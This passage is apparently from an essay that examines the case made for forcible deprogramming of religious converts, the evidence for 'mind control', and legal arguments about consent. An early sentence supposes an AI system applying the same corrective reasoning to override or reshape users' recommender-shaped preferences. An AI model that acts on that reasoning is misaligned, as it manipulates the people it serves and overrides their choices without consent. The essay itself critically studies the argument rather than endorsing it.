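# The argument that prior manipulation justifies corrective counter-manipulation

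## Forcible deprogramming and the argument made for it

Deprogramming was the practice of making a convert give up a religious group and its beliefs, usually by force and usually paid for by relatives. It began in California in 1971 and had almost disappeared from North America by the mid-1990s. Most of the converts were adults, who had a legal right to choose their religion. Deprogrammers and their supporters often admitted that taking an adult by force was illegal. They argued that the group had already taken the convert's freedom through mind control (also called brainwashing), a claimed power to override a member's ability to choose, and that deprogramming restored that freedom.

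That defence is a case of the corrective argument, which holds that because manipulation produced a person's choice, others may override or reshape the choice to restore the person's autonomy. The argument doesn't depend on religion or physical force, and it could equally justify counter-manipulation, which is manipulation used against the effects of someone else's manipulation. An AI system could apply it to users whose tastes were shaped by a recommender system (software that chooses what a user sees next). Deprogramming is the natural place to start because people acted on the argument for about twenty years and had to defend it in public.

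### New religions and alarmed parents

The deprogramming controversy began while American religion was changing quickly. Over about a decade, evangelical and fundamentalist churches grew by 30 to 40 percent while liberal denominations lost 10 to 15 percent of their members, according to figures collected in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy* by Anthony (1980–81), a critic of deprogramming. Mystical religions of Hindu, Buddhist and Sufi origin were spreading too, as were "human potential" movements such as est and Scientology. There were also a number of authoritarian sects, which drew their members out of ordinary society and into communities of their own.

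These sects were rather small. Siegel (1978), in *Deprogramming Religious Cultists*, repeated press estimates of 200 to 1,000 new groups of all kinds, with one to three million mostly college-age followers, but these ranges are too wide to have been based on much counting. The best known was the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, which claimed 10,000 to 30,000 American members. Perhaps 2,000 to 10,000 of them served full time. These members lived in church centres with separate dormitories for men and women, spent up to sixteen hours a day raising money and recruiting, slept five or six hours, and married partners whom Moon selected. If a member's family objected, the church attributed the objection to Satan.

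Converts came largely from middle-class homes, and many had attended college. The lawyer LeMoult, who opposed deprogramming, wrote in *Deprogramming Members of Religious Sects* (1978) that when children who had smoked marijuana and ridden motorcycles began serenely quoting Scripture or wearing saffron robes, the change in manner seemed to upset parents at least as much as the theology did. *Ted Patrick Acquitted*, in Christianity Today, describes one family's worries, which also came out in court. Daniel Voll, whose father Eugene was a Lutheran school principal in Connecticut, joined the New Testament Missionary Fellowship, a charismatic community of about forty people in New York, most of them students or in paid work. Daniel came home less often. He gave up his plan to enter the Lutheran ministry, destroyed his rock records so that they would not contaminate his younger brother and sisters,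 and took leave from Yale to work on the group's publications.

Parents wanted an explanation for changes like these, and brainwashing provided one. The word had become familiar in the 1950s from accounts of communist "re-education" in China and of American prisoners in the Korean War. Events of the 1970s kept the idea current. Kent and Szimhart (2002), in *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, mention Charles Manson's control over his followers, Patricia Hearst's change from kidnap victim to terrorist, and the murders and suicides of Jim Jones's followers in Guyana in 1978. In *Deprogramming*, the sociologists Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall give a less sympathetic account of how parents reached the idea. In their reconstruction, parents reason that their son has taken up a strange religion, that only strange people would do so voluntarily, and that their son is not strange, so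 somebody must have tricked or brainwashed him.

### Ted Patrick and the parents' organisations

Ted Patrick was a community relations representative for Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. In 1971 members of the Children of God, a communal Christian sect, tried to convert his son and nephew, and other families complained to him about the group around the same time. Patrick investigated, at one point pretending to join. According to Kent and Szimhart, he concluded that such groups were "programming" people and that only force would break their hold. He coined the word "deprogramming" for this remedy. He had left high school early and had no training in psychology or psychiatry. By August 1973 he was telling reporters that he had carried out more than a hundred successful deprogrammings and inspired hundreds of others. He was still at work in 1990, when the Los Angeles Times article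 *Deprogrammer Admits Targeting Amish Woman* credited him with turning the practice into a national movement.

Parents organised at the same time. FREECOG, the Parents Committee to Free Our Sons and Daughters from the Children of God, formed around 1971. The Citizens Freedom Foundation followed in 1974 with a wider range of targets, and became the Cult Awareness Network in the mid-1980s. Shupe and colleagues, who interviewed leaders of these groups from 1976 on, found that relatives of converts were the largest group of members. Former converts also joined, and those who had been deprogrammed were especially likely to become activists. A few psychiatrists, physicians and other professionals were members too, and their standing made the talk of brainwashing seem more scientifically credible.

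Accounts differ on how closely the organisations were involved in abductions. The CAN Reform Group's *An Indictment of the Cult Awareness Network* (1995) accuses the network's officers of running a clearing house for kidnappers, and quotes a former deprogrammer, Mark Blocksom, who estimated that half of his 200 cases came to him directly or indirectly through the network. It is a campaigning document by the network's declared enemies. Kent and Szimhart hold that the network played no formal role, and point out that in 1988 its board forbade officers and paid staff to take part in involuntary cases. But Szimhart was himself a deprogrammer. Both sides agree that deprogrammers went to the organisations' conferences and met parents there who might hire them.

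### From seizure to renunciation

Forcible deprogramming began with an abduction in the street. Relatives and hired men waited until the convert was alone, or lured the convert out by inventing an illness or death in the family, and then forced the convert into a car. Wes Lockwood, a twenty-year-old Yale student in the same fellowship as Daniel Voll, was taken this way in the winter of 1972–73. In Patrick's account, which Siegel quotes, Lockwood's father threw him headfirst at the front seat. Lockwood broke loose, shouting for the police, and Patrick grabbed him by the groin and shoved him into the back. The Lockwoods then telephoned the Volls to recommend Patrick. When Patrick and Daniel's father, Eugene Voll, tried to take Daniel two weeks before his twenty-first birthday, police stopped them, and Daniel pressed charges. Eugene Voll conceded on the witness stand that he did not know what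 deprogramming might accomplish. The jury acquitted Patrick.

After the seizure, the captors confined the convert, sometimes in an upstairs room with the windows nailed shut, the doors locked and the telephones removed. They also limited the convert's sleep. "I can stay here three, four months. Even longer," Patrick told one convert, according to the passages from his book that LeMoult cites. Most sessions were far shorter. The Kirkus review of the book, *Let Our Children Go*, gives a range from an hour to eleven days. LeMoult also found reports of people held for more than three weeks, and one woman who said she had escaped after seventy-five days.

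The deprogrammer, the family and often some former members then took turns questioning the convert about contradictions in the group's teaching, the leader's wealth and the parents' grief. Shupe and colleagues identify argument as the basic technique. Converts could resist it by staying silent or chanting, and some deprogrammers used violence to make them answer. One leader in the parents' movement told the sociologists that in the early days deprogrammers would pick a man up and throw him down if he refused to speak. The leader said this had changed, but that too much physical abuse remained. Patrick describes having four relatives hold down a twenty-year-old Hare Krishna devotee while Patrick cut off the tuft of hair the young man wore as part of his religion. He reports with satisfaction that "inside of an hour, he was out of it."

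Deprogramming aimed at a renunciation, which often came suddenly. Sylvia Buford, who worked with Patrick, said that the convert reaches a breaking point and begins to listen, then voices complaints against the group, and finally identifies with the deprogrammers and thinks as the group's opponent. LeMoult reprints part of an account that Lockwood gave more than a year after his own deprogramming. A trivial dispute over a newspaper clipping made Lockwood cry, and his father took this as a sign that he was free. Lockwood decided to pretend that he was, and to escape once they trusted him. The next morning, afraid that they would go after a friend, he put his arms through a plate-glass window and badly cut the right one. He later reconciled with his captors and testified against his former associates.

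In 1976 and 1977 a fake nine-page deprogramming "manual" circulated in several countries, recommending starvation, forced nudity and sex with the captive. Kent and Szimhart show that it was fake and connect it with Scientology's Guardian Office. The American Civil Liberties Union took it for genuine, and so did Siegel, whose footnotes repeat its contents. No reliable count exists of how often deprogrammers used force. Kent and Szimhart report a survey of more than 400 former members in which 71 percent had been deprogrammed and about 40 percent had been abducted. Dubrow-Eichel (1990), in *Deprogramming*, describes a five-day case at the mild end. A Hare Krishna devotee learned at the outset that he could not leave the car, soon agreed to stay and listen, and then took part in what was mostly a long conversation. Dubrow-Eichel started observing only after that agreement and already counselled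 former members for a living, so his case is poor evidence about the rougher ones.

Some counsellors refused to use force even in the 1970s, and their approach, called exit counselling, gradually prevailed during the 1980s. The family prepares with the counsellor, then asks the member to talk, much as families confront a relative about drinking. The member is free to leave at any time. Kent and Szimhart attribute the change partly to lawsuits and partly to ethical doubts. Some counsellors had also qualified in psychology or social work and could lose their professional standing over an abduction. Szimhart, who started in 1986, estimates that fewer than a tenth of his 300 or more cases began with force, and he stopped taking forcible cases in 1991.

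### Patrick's justification

Patrick made his case in *Let Our Children Go!* (1976), written with Tom Dulack. He acknowledged that deprogramming involves "kidnapping at the very least", and often assault as well, in a passage that the CAN Reform Group quotes against him. According to LeMoult's summary of the book, he defended it by arguing that the groups had already psychologically kidnapped their recruits and deprived them of free will, and that the deprogrammer was only bringing the recruits back to reality. Patrick also thought that nobody else would act. In Kirkus Reviews' paraphrase, he asked what a parent was to do when the state let religious institutions get away with tricks that would put anyone else in jail.

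His ally William West maintained in a 1975 pamphlet, quoted by Shupe and colleagues, that most of the converts in question had undergone a "pseudo-conversion", so deprogramming did not replace one set of beliefs with another. Another ally, the psychiatrist John Clark, told a Vermont senate committee that cult members had an "original" personality, formed in the normal course of growing up, and an "imposed" one that lasted as long as the group's influence did. On this view, deprogramming brought back the original personality. Siegel reports that deprogrammers likewise claimed to be undoing something that had been done to the convert, rather than doing something to the convert.

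The case for deprogramming mixes two aims. Patrick's book gives the deprogrammer's aim as "to restore new converts of unorthodox religious groups to society", which sounds like a return to conventional life. According to Kent and Szimhart, many deprogrammers thought it at least as important to restore critical thinking, so that the person could decide independently. The argument that deprogramming corrects earlier manipulation depends on this second aim.

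### Autonomy, manipulation, coercion and paternalism

A person is autonomous when they govern their life by their own values and reasoning. A student who reads about an order of nuns, argues with herself for a year and then takes her vows acts autonomously, even if her parents grieve. Independence, or freedom from control by other people, is part of autonomy but not enough for it. A man delirious with fever is under nobody's control, but he is in no state to govern his life.

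Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and works by trickery, pressure or bypassing a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, but clear cases are easy to find. Suppose a recruiter invites a lonely student to a free dinner without saying which church is hosting it, and a dozen members then show him rehearsed affection until he feels it would be insulting to leave. They have not given him any reason to believe their doctrine or threatened him.

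Coercion is getting someone to comply by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. A deprogrammer who tells a locked-up convert that he can go home once he recants is coercing him. A coerced person normally knows it and will say so when it is safe to speak, whereas a manipulated person may sincerely report that the choice was free. A convert's insistence that "I am here because I want to be" is therefore strong evidence against coercion but much weaker evidence against manipulation.

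Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice without their consent and for their own good. Hiding a friend's cigarettes to protect their health is paternalistic. So is a law that fines drivers for not wearing a seat belt, if its purpose is to protect those drivers.

### The corrective argument in five premises

With these terms the deprogrammers' case can take a more exact form:

1. Mind control produced the person's choice.
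2. A choice produced in that way has lost its claim to respect.
3. Intervening returns the person's own power to choose.
4. That end justifies means that would otherwise wrong the person.
5. The intervener is entitled to judge that all this holds.

The conclusion is that the intervener may override or reshape the choice. When the argument is applied outside religious groups, another kind of manipulation replaces mind control in premise 1, and the rest is unchanged.

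Few deprogrammers spelled out all five premises. The closest version from the period is a three-step "rationale" that Shupe and colleagues drew from interviews and pamphlets. The steps are that deception, hypnosis, drugs or deprivation caused the conversion; that the convert is now psychologically enslaved and can act only as a manipulator directs; and that reversing the process is necessary to restore free will. The first two steps are a detailed version of premise 1, and the third is premise 3 with a claim of necessity added. Premise 2 came mostly from lawyers. According to Anthony, the legal scholar Richard Delgado argued that freedom of religion presupposes freedom of thought, so the constitutional guarantee does not cover a brainwashed convert. Premise 4 appears in deprogrammers' common plea that an illegal seizure prevented a greater evil. Premise 5 usually went unstated, but LeMoult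 drew attention to it by asking what authority and qualifications deprogrammers had to decide who was brainwashed.

The case of the Hare Krishna devotee whose hair Patrick cut off shows how the premises work together. The young man protested that he was a legal adult and that the tuft was part of his religion. His protest would ordinarily be decisive, but under premises 1 and 2, if mind control produced his devotion, it also produced his protest, which therefore binds nobody. That alone doesn't justify intervening, since intervention might not help. Premise 3 adds a reason to intervene, which is the prospect that he will afterwards be able to decide for himself. Premise 4 is meant to justify the force, including cutting his hair and having four relatives hold him down. Because he denies all of this, someone else has to decide whether it is true, and under premise 5 that person is Patrick.

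The premises are also of different kinds. Premise 1 is a claim about the past that evidence could in principle settle. Premise 3 predicts what an intervention will do, and could be false even when premise 1 is true. Premises 2 and 4 are moral claims that no study of converts could establish. Premise 5 concerns authority, and someone could accept the other four about a particular convert but deny that a hired stranger, or a parent, is the right person to act on them.

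### How it differs from ordinary paternalism

A paternalist usually admits that the choice belongs to the person and overrides it anyway. Legislators who require seat belts, for example, accept that some drivers prefer to go without one but decide that their safety matters more. Under the corrective argument, the convert has not yet made a choice that anyone could override. According to *Joining a 'cult'*, the parents held that they were rescuing their adult children from people who had made them powerless, not interfering with their right to choose a religion.

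The argument for deprogramming is closer to what philosophers call soft paternalism, which is interference with conduct that is not really voluntary. If you knock a glass of cleaning fluid out of the hand of a guest who does not know what is in it, you have not overruled her decision, because she never decided to drink cleaning fluid. Deprogrammers in effect treat the convert like this guest. But the guest will thank you as soon as she learns what was in the glass, whereas the convert has usually heard the accusations against the group and rejects them. Deprogrammers explain that rejection as another effect of mind control.

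The two arguments also differ in what counts as success. Restraining a convert for the sake of her health succeeds if she ends up healthier, whatever she thinks about it, but restraining her to restore her power to choose succeeds only if she can afterwards think the matter over and choose for herself, including choosing to go back to the group. Families seldom separated the two arguments. Kent and Szimhart report that parents feared for their children's physical and emotional well-being as well as for their freedom of mind. A mother who said that the group had deceived her daughter and was ruining her health was giving both a corrective reason and a paternalist one, and the paternalist reason would remain even if nobody had controlled the daughter's mind.

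## The evidence that converts were under mind control

The justification for deprogramming depended on premise 1, that mind control had produced the convert's choice. Psychologists, sociologists and judges argued over this premise through the 1980s, and most of their evidence came from one group, the Unification Church.

### From prison camps to weekend workshops

The theory began as an explanation for why some American prisoners in the Korean War appeared to adopt their captors' beliefs. Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA operative, proposed that sophisticated techniques of "brainwashing" had overcome their free will. In 1961 the psychiatrist Robert Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein published the scholarly books on which later versions of the theory rely. They drew on the experience of prisoners in China and concluded that "coercive persuasion" was real and remarkably effective,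 according to the federal district court's history of the theory in *United States v. Fishman* (N.D. Cal. 1990).

These prisoners had endured confinement, long isolation, deprivation, torture and threats of death. In 1987 the American Psychological Association and 23 scholars and other professionals attacked the use of the theory against religious groups in a brief filed in a California lawsuit. Even they accepted that some people might temporarily adopt their captors' beliefs under such conditions, because a prisoner could well think his survival depended on it.

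Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had written about prisoners of war in the 1950s, extended the theory to groups that did not physically confine their members. She and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson defined coercive persuasion as manipulating the social influences around a recruit so systematically that the recruit loses the capacity to exercise free will and judgment. According to the 1987 brief, they only hinted at how this worked, and the identifiable methods were flattery and affection, constant company, lectures, prayer, group singing, exercise, and discussions of what recruits felt guilty about. Singer and the social psychologist Richard Ofshe later maintained that they could determine how much non-physical pressure would overcome the will of a person with a particular personality.

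Critics objected that Singer had dropped physical confinement, the element that made the theory plausible. She had a fair answer on the history. Schein had applied his model to anyone "constrained by physical, social or psychological forces from leaving the influencing situation", and the scale of influence in his and Lifton's work included college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous. Singer and Ofshe (1990), in *Thought Reform Programs and the Production of Psychiatric Casualties*, add that the Chinese programmes also ran outside prisons, in "revolutionary universities" and elsewhere.

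But a scale this broad is of little use to a deprogrammer. If it includes army training and Alcoholics Anonymous, a church's place on it doesn't show that the church's members have lost the power to choose. A guest at a weekend workshop also has no motive to agree comparable to that of a prisoner whose life may depend on it.

### What the recruiters did

The claimed process is easier to judge in a particular case. David Molko and Tracy Leal joined the Unification Church in California in 1979. Deprogrammers hired by their parents later abducted them, after which both renounced the church and sued it. The Supreme Court of California recounted their story at length in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). Because the church had won in the lower courts without a trial, the court had to read the record in the plaintiffs' favour. The account below is therefore their version, although the church conceded,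 for the purposes of the argument, that its members had lied about who they were.

The recruiters began by hiding their connection to the Unification Church. Two of them approached Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate who was unsure about his future, at a San Francisco bus stop and invited him to dinner with an "international community" of socially conscious people. When he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no. Leal, who was 19 and changing buses, told her recruiters that she did not want to get involved with a religious group, and they replied that their members came from different religious backgrounds. Molko found out on his twelfth day that he was with the Unification Church, and Leal found out after 22 days. A member told Molko that people who had heard bad things about the church tended not to listen if they knew its name beforehand.

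Members began isolating Molko at the dinner, where they kept him apart from the other guests and in constant conversation. They then pressed him to visit a farm at Boonville, several hours north, in a van leaving within minutes. At the farm, a member accompanied him everywhere, even to the bathroom. Another recruit, Chris Edwards, could telephone home only while a member listened, according to The New York Review of Books.

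The schedule ran from group calisthenics through lectures, discussions, more exercise and singing, with no time alone, and Molko fell asleep exhausted at the end of the first day. ICSA's *Coping with Triggers*, written for former members of such groups, mentions a reporter who infiltrated a Unification Church camp. He arrived at three in the morning, and the leaders woke the recruits for calisthenics at half past six.

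Group pressure was mostly friendly. When Molko asked to go back to San Francisco after two days, his recruiters told him that he was free to leave and that a bus would depart at three in the morning, but urged him to stay for important information coming later. He stayed, and when he asked again on Friday, they again persuaded him to stay. Guilt was another source of pressure, first in the small-group discussions and later in the teaching that his parents were agents of Satan. He had accepted that teaching by the time his parents flew in from Florida to see him.

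The last step in the theory is dependence, which the group is supposed to create by amplifying a recruit's anxieties and then offering itself as the relief. By the second week Molko was disoriented and in despair about his future. He stayed on when he learned the group's name, went through another five to seven weeks of training, and gave the church $6,000. He then took the California bar exam because church leaders thought a lawyer would be useful.

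Much of this counts as manipulation, since it worked by trickery and pressure. Whether it was also mind control depends on whether the recruits could still decide to leave once they heard the truth. Molko and Leal maintained that they could not. But a more ordinary explanation fits the same facts. After twelve days among people who treated him warmly, a man with no settled plans might stay because he had grown fond of them and begun to believe what they taught.

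Galanti (1984), in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, offers some support for this second reading. Galanti, an anthropologist, attended a three-day workshop under an assumed identity at Camp K, where Molko had trained. She expected to find brainwashing techniques and found none, but she was struck by how subtle and powerful the socialisation was and by how much the members had influenced her.

Recruiting methods varied from place to place. In the panel discussion *Effects of Cult Membership and Activities* (1980–81), the sociologist Thomas Robbins associated the disguised approach especially with the Unification Church's west coast branch. He had attended one of its workshops in 1974 and found it heavy-handed and manipulative, but he knew immediately that it was a religious meeting. Workshops he saw at Yale, however, were very deceptive. Robbins pointed out that it is hard to meet the Hare Krishnas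 without realising that they are religious. So probably nobody had tricked the devotee whose hair Ted Patrick cut off about what sort of group he was joining.

### How many people joined and stayed

If recruiters could override the will, a large share of the people exposed to them should have joined. The British sociologist Eileen Barker collected the best-known figures. She surveyed 224 British members of the Unification Church, 217 people who had attended its workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend, according to the British Religion in Numbers catalogue. She could therefore compare people who joined with people who heard the same lectures and went home. Of more than 1,000 people she studied in 1979, fewer than 10 percent agreed to join for longer than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members after two years.

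The psychiatrist Marc Galanter obtained similar results. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he tested people passing through a 21-day sequence of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days, 71 percent dropped out. The 29 percent who continued already felt closer to the group than those who left, and accepted more of its creed. Of all the participants, 9 percent joined, and the 1987 brief reports that fewer than 6 percent were members a year later. About three in ten of those who stayed after the opening weekend joined, but they had already shown that they liked what they heard.

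The 1987 brief argued that these figures settled the matter, because a scientist cannot observe a person's will but can observe how widely people's behaviour varies in a given situation. When a healthy beggar asks for money, some people give and most walk on. When a mugger with a knife asks, nearly everyone pays, and that uniformity is what makes mugging coercive. By this standard, a workshop that nine in ten guests decline to follow up is much more like begging. Singer had conceded in a 1984 deposition that the recruitment figures were generally valid.

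The figures rule out an irresistible technique. They are also strong evidence against the claim that converts can never leave unaided. By Barker's numbers, about six in ten of those who joined had left within two years, and Robbins cites several observers who found substantial voluntary turnover among the Hare Krishnas as well.

Low recruitment rates don't rule out deception. A fraudulent investment letter may bring in one reply for every hundred sent, but the people who reply have still lost their money to a fraud. Low rates also don't show that everyone who joined did so freely, because a method that fails with most people might still overwhelm a few. Similarly, high turnover doesn't show that members were free of pressure before they left, just as a wife who leaves a controlling husband after two years may have been under severe pressure throughout.

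The low rates in Barker's workshop samples are also weaker evidence about Boonville than the 1987 brief makes them seem, because the samples came from the London area, while the worst stories of disguised recruitment came from northern California. Barker herself noticed differences of style between places. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) repeats her remark that someone in Liverpool once told her she had a beautiful nose, whereas in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

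The brief concedes that the workshops might in some circumstances count as coercive for a susceptible minority, if experts could describe a type of person who typically responded to them by joining. Singer and Benson had not tried to describe one. Barker looked for signs of special vulnerability and found that the people one would have expected to be easiest to persuade mostly didn't join. Galanter did find that joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group than people who dropped out late. That could mean that recruiters succeeded with the lonely, or that people with few commitments are freer to take up a demanding new one.

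### Testing the members themselves

Deprogrammers also made claims about converts' current state of mind. Patrick told Wes Lockwood's father that his son was a robot or a zombie who was beyond reasoning. But *Joining a 'cult'* points out that, by Patrick's own account, Lockwood had lived in his Yale dormitory, held a part-time job and passed his classes throughout his two and a half years in the group. Emily Dietz, whose parents tried three times to have her deprogrammed, became interested in the Divine Light Mission at fifteen. She then finished high school in the top 3 percent of her class and spent three years at college before becoming a full-time member. Molko was leaving the bar examination when his abductors seized him.

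*Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), by J. Thomas Ungerleider and David Wellisch, reports on psychiatric interviews and psychological tests of 50 members and former members of various groups. The subjects fell into four categories: members who feared deprogramming, members who had returned to their group after it, former members who had left through deprogramming, and former members who had left without it. Ungerleider and Wellisch found no insanity or mental illness in the legal sense in any category. Nothing in the tests of intellect, personality and mental status suggested that these people were less able than others to make sound judgments and legal decisions about themselves and their property. The members seemed to share a "strong ideological hunger".

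All 50 people in the sample had contacted the researchers about deprogramming, and a member who fears abduction has a strong reason to appear sane and contented to a psychiatrist. In *Research on Destructive Cults*, Langone argues that Ungerleider and Wellisch gave too little weight to such motives. He also objects that only 66 percent of the married Unification Church members in Galanter's later survey returned the questionnaire, and that committed members with bad experiences may have preferred not to describe them. Both objections are sound, although Langone was a prominent critic of these groups.

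Better sampling would still not have answered the most careful version of Singer's claim, that converts keep their intelligence and can do calculus or sign a lease, but cannot think critically about the group. This is possible, and people in love with untrustworthy partners may be in a similar condition, but it is hard to test. If the only symptom of control is that the convert hears the objections and stays, then the diagnosis only redescribes the disagreement. A devout Catholic who hears the objections to Catholicism and stays has the same symptom.

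### The defenders' reply

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki offers stronger support for the theory. He spent years living in religious communes around the country, washing dishes and praying with the members. In *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, a magazine article, he describes people who lost weight, withdrew, and became impossible to talk to. At first he took this for a spiritual crisis like those of Saint Teresa and Saint John of the Cross, but reading Lifton led him to reconsider.

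Zablocki was describing people who already lived in these communities, so a count of workshop guests could not have included them. A defender can therefore accept all of Barker's figures and still hold that some groups gain an abnormal power over some of those who stay for months or years. Conditions inside a few organisations were also harsher than in any workshop. Critics had concluded that the word "brainwashing" fits only groups that confine and physically maltreat their members. Stephen Kent notes this restriction in *Brainwashing in Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)* and applies the word to a programme within Scientology.

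This reply seems to be the strongest, but it makes the theory much narrower. Zablocki's evidence is one observer's impressions without a comparison group, and his own first explanation remains possible. Even if he is right, a deprogrammer would need to show that a particular group had influenced a particular convert in this way. That would have been hard to show for a group like Daniel Voll's, whose members mostly studied or held ordinary jobs.

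Much of the other evidence for mind control was poor. Anthony went through the sources behind Richard Delgado's legal case for compulsory deprogramming and found a popular book by two journalists, magazine exposés, often unsworn testimony to a Vermont senate committee, and an article by a doctor whose son, a Hare Krishna, had twice been the target of deprogrammers. Former members' testimony matters more, but Molko and Leal described their recruitment only after deprogrammers had persuaded them to renounce the church, and the way members leave may affect the story they later tell. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, observes that a brainwashing account relieves nearly everyone except the group of responsibility for the conversion, which makes the account convenient but not necessarily false.

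### The psychologists fail to take a position

In 1983 the American Psychological Association agreed to set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion, chaired by Singer. The association considered her theory twice in 1987. In February, before ruling on the task force's report, it signed the brief that called the theory unscientific. In March it moved to withdraw its name, and it later explained that its concerns were procedural and that it had never rejected the brief as inaccurate.

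The association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility rejected the report itself, *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* by Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, on 11 May. The American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987) says the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" required for the association's approval. Two board members and two outside experts had reviewed it. One of the outside experts, Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut, thought the task force had an extremely difficult job in a field with "no good, hard data", but found the report biased. He noted that it gave no data to support its statement that a significant percentage of cult members suffer harm. The other, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa, wrote that the term "brainwashing" explains nothing and that psychologists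 don't know much about techniques of persuasion of any kind.

Opponents of the theory have often cited this memorandum as a finding that mind control is unscientific. *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 2000) points out that they left out a paragraph in which the board wrote that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Amitrani and Di Marzio rightly insist that the association rejected the report, not the theory. The episode is still discouraging for the theory, because Singer and five colleagues, including some of its most committed supporters, had several years to assemble the evidence, and all four reviewers found serious deficiencies in their report.

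### Two courts

Steven Fishman was charged with eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits by deceit. He pleaded insanity and wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify that Scientology's influence techniques had helped to cause his state of mind. Federal courts at that time admitted a scientific theory only if it was generally accepted in its field. The federal district court for Northern California had similar numbers of statements from reputable experts on each side, so it looked to the professional associations. Neither the psychologists' association nor the sociologists' had endorsed the theory. The judge excluded the testimony about thought reform, remarking that at best the experts disagreed about whether the theory was generally accepted.

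That ruling was about whether the field accepted the theory, and a theory can be true before its field accepts it. But Fishman had the burden of proof, and a person who wants to seize an adult based on the same theory should surely bear a burden at least as heavy. The Supreme Court replaced the general-acceptance rule for federal courts in 1993, and *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Evidence in Light of Daubert* argues that testimony based on the theory fails the newer standard too.

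The Supreme Court of California had been more receptive in Molko and Leal's case. The church argued that both of them knew its identity before they became formal members, so its lies could not have caused them to join. They answered that by then the church had made them incapable of refusing. The court cited Lifton and Schein for the view that brainwashing exists, and other writers for the view that it doesn't exist or works only alongside physical abuse or restraint. It declined to choose between them and treated the disagreement as a reason to hold a trial. It allowed the claims for fraud, emotional distress and the return of Molko's $6,000 to go forward, but not the claim for false imprisonment.

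The court objected mainly to the deception. It observed that a novice who enters a monastery knowingly submits to intense influence, whereas Molko and Leal had undergone something similar without their knowledge or consent. Its claim that this process can lead to schizophrenia and suicide relied on the same article by Delgado whose sources Anthony had found very weak. In *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, a partial dissent in the same case, Anderson objected that the decision would make a church liable for religious persuasion, contrary to the First Amendment.

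*Molko* and *Fishman* can be reconciled because they decided different questions. In *Fishman*, the federal judge ruled on what experts could tell a jury. In *Molko*, the California court allowed two former members to take their case to a jury, holding that their own sworn statements raised the question even without Singer's evidence. But their fraud claim still depended on the theory of mind control, because the lies explain how Molko came to be at Boonville but not why he stayed after the twelfth day. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear *Molko* in 1989 and the parties settled, so no jury decided whether he could have left.

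## Why a manipulated choice might lose its claim to respect

If a jury had found that David Molko could not have left the Unification Church after his twelfth day, premise 1 would be true of him. His deprogrammers would still have needed premise 2, that a choice produced by mind control has lost its claim to respect. Medical consent seems to support this premise. If a surgeon lies about an operation, the patient's signature doesn't really permit it, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent as well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). But a signature covers one operation on one day, while a convert may go on choosing the same life for years, even after she finds out about the lie.

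### Delgado's argument from consent

Richard Delgado, the legal scholar who argued that freedom of religion presupposes freedom of thought, gave the most careful defence of premise 2. Many converts said they were happy, and as he explained in *Effects of Cult Membership and Activities*, the law is reluctant to call something a harm when the people undergoing it may consider it a blessing. So he had to show that the converts had never really consented.

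Delgado made his case in *Religious Totalism* (1977) and again in *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free* (1984). Courts usually treat a decision as voluntary if the person had both knowledge and capacity, meaning that she knew what she was agreeing to and could understand it, weigh it and decide. A recruit at her first dinner has the capacity but not the knowledge, because the recruiters hide the group's name, the fact that it is religious, and what membership will demand. She learns these things over the following weeks, but by then isolation, lost sleep, poor food, chanting and guilt have worn down her ability to judge them. In *Religious Totalism as Slavery*, Delgado wrote that "when capacity is high, knowledge is low", and vice versa. Since she never has both at once, she never gives informed consent.

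Molko and Leal used much the same reasoning when the church pointed out that they had learned its name before joining. The argument is more plausible than Ted Patrick's talk of zombies because it doesn't require any moment at which the group overpowers the recruit.

Robbins, the sociologist who had attended Unification Church workshops, raised two objections in *Constructing Cultist Mind Control*. One was that few groups fit the pattern. The Hare Krishnas screened newcomers for six months, which gave them plenty of time to learn about the discipline. Robbins also spent a few days around the Church of Bible Understanding in New York in the mid-1970s. Its members lived in dirty lofts and gave their pay to the leaders, and he thought any visitor would have noticed this.

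His other objection is about timing, and I think it does more damage even where recruiters did lie.

The longest deception he had heard of lasted about three weeks, so the recruit would have to lose her capacity within that time. Torture might do that, but these groups didn't use it. Delgado's argument works only if the recruit loses her capacity before she learns the facts. If her capacity is only reduced, there will be a day when she knows the facts and can still judge them well enough. Patients validly consent to surgery when they are frightened and short of sleep. In a passage that Robbins quotes, Delgado claims only that "one or the other is always impaired to some degree", which is true of many important decisions.

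Delgado also uses "capacity" in two senses. In medicine it means the ability to understand and weigh a decision. The 1984 article uses a much more demanding standard, under which the convert has lost capacity because she can no longer assess her membership independently. Most parents can't assess their own children independently, and a woman who has been happily married for thirty years may be unable to assess her husband that way. Robbins responds similarly to the claim that recruits can't leave because they have bonded with the members, asking whether a man who loves his spouse is a prisoner in his marriage.

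### Shapiro's objection and Delgado's reply

The legal writer Robert Shapiro objected that Delgado and his allies were treating strong faith as a symptom. In a 1978 article that Robbins quotes, he noted that they inferred incapacity from total involvement in a movement, indifference to public affairs and black-and-white thinking, all of which are found together in many devout people. Shapiro argued that when converts put faith above reason, the intensity of their faith should not end up "being used as proof of their incompetence". He would allow intervention only for someone "demonstrably deprived of his 'own' mind by specific techniques of involuntary coercion", a standard that Delgado quotes as typical of his opponents.

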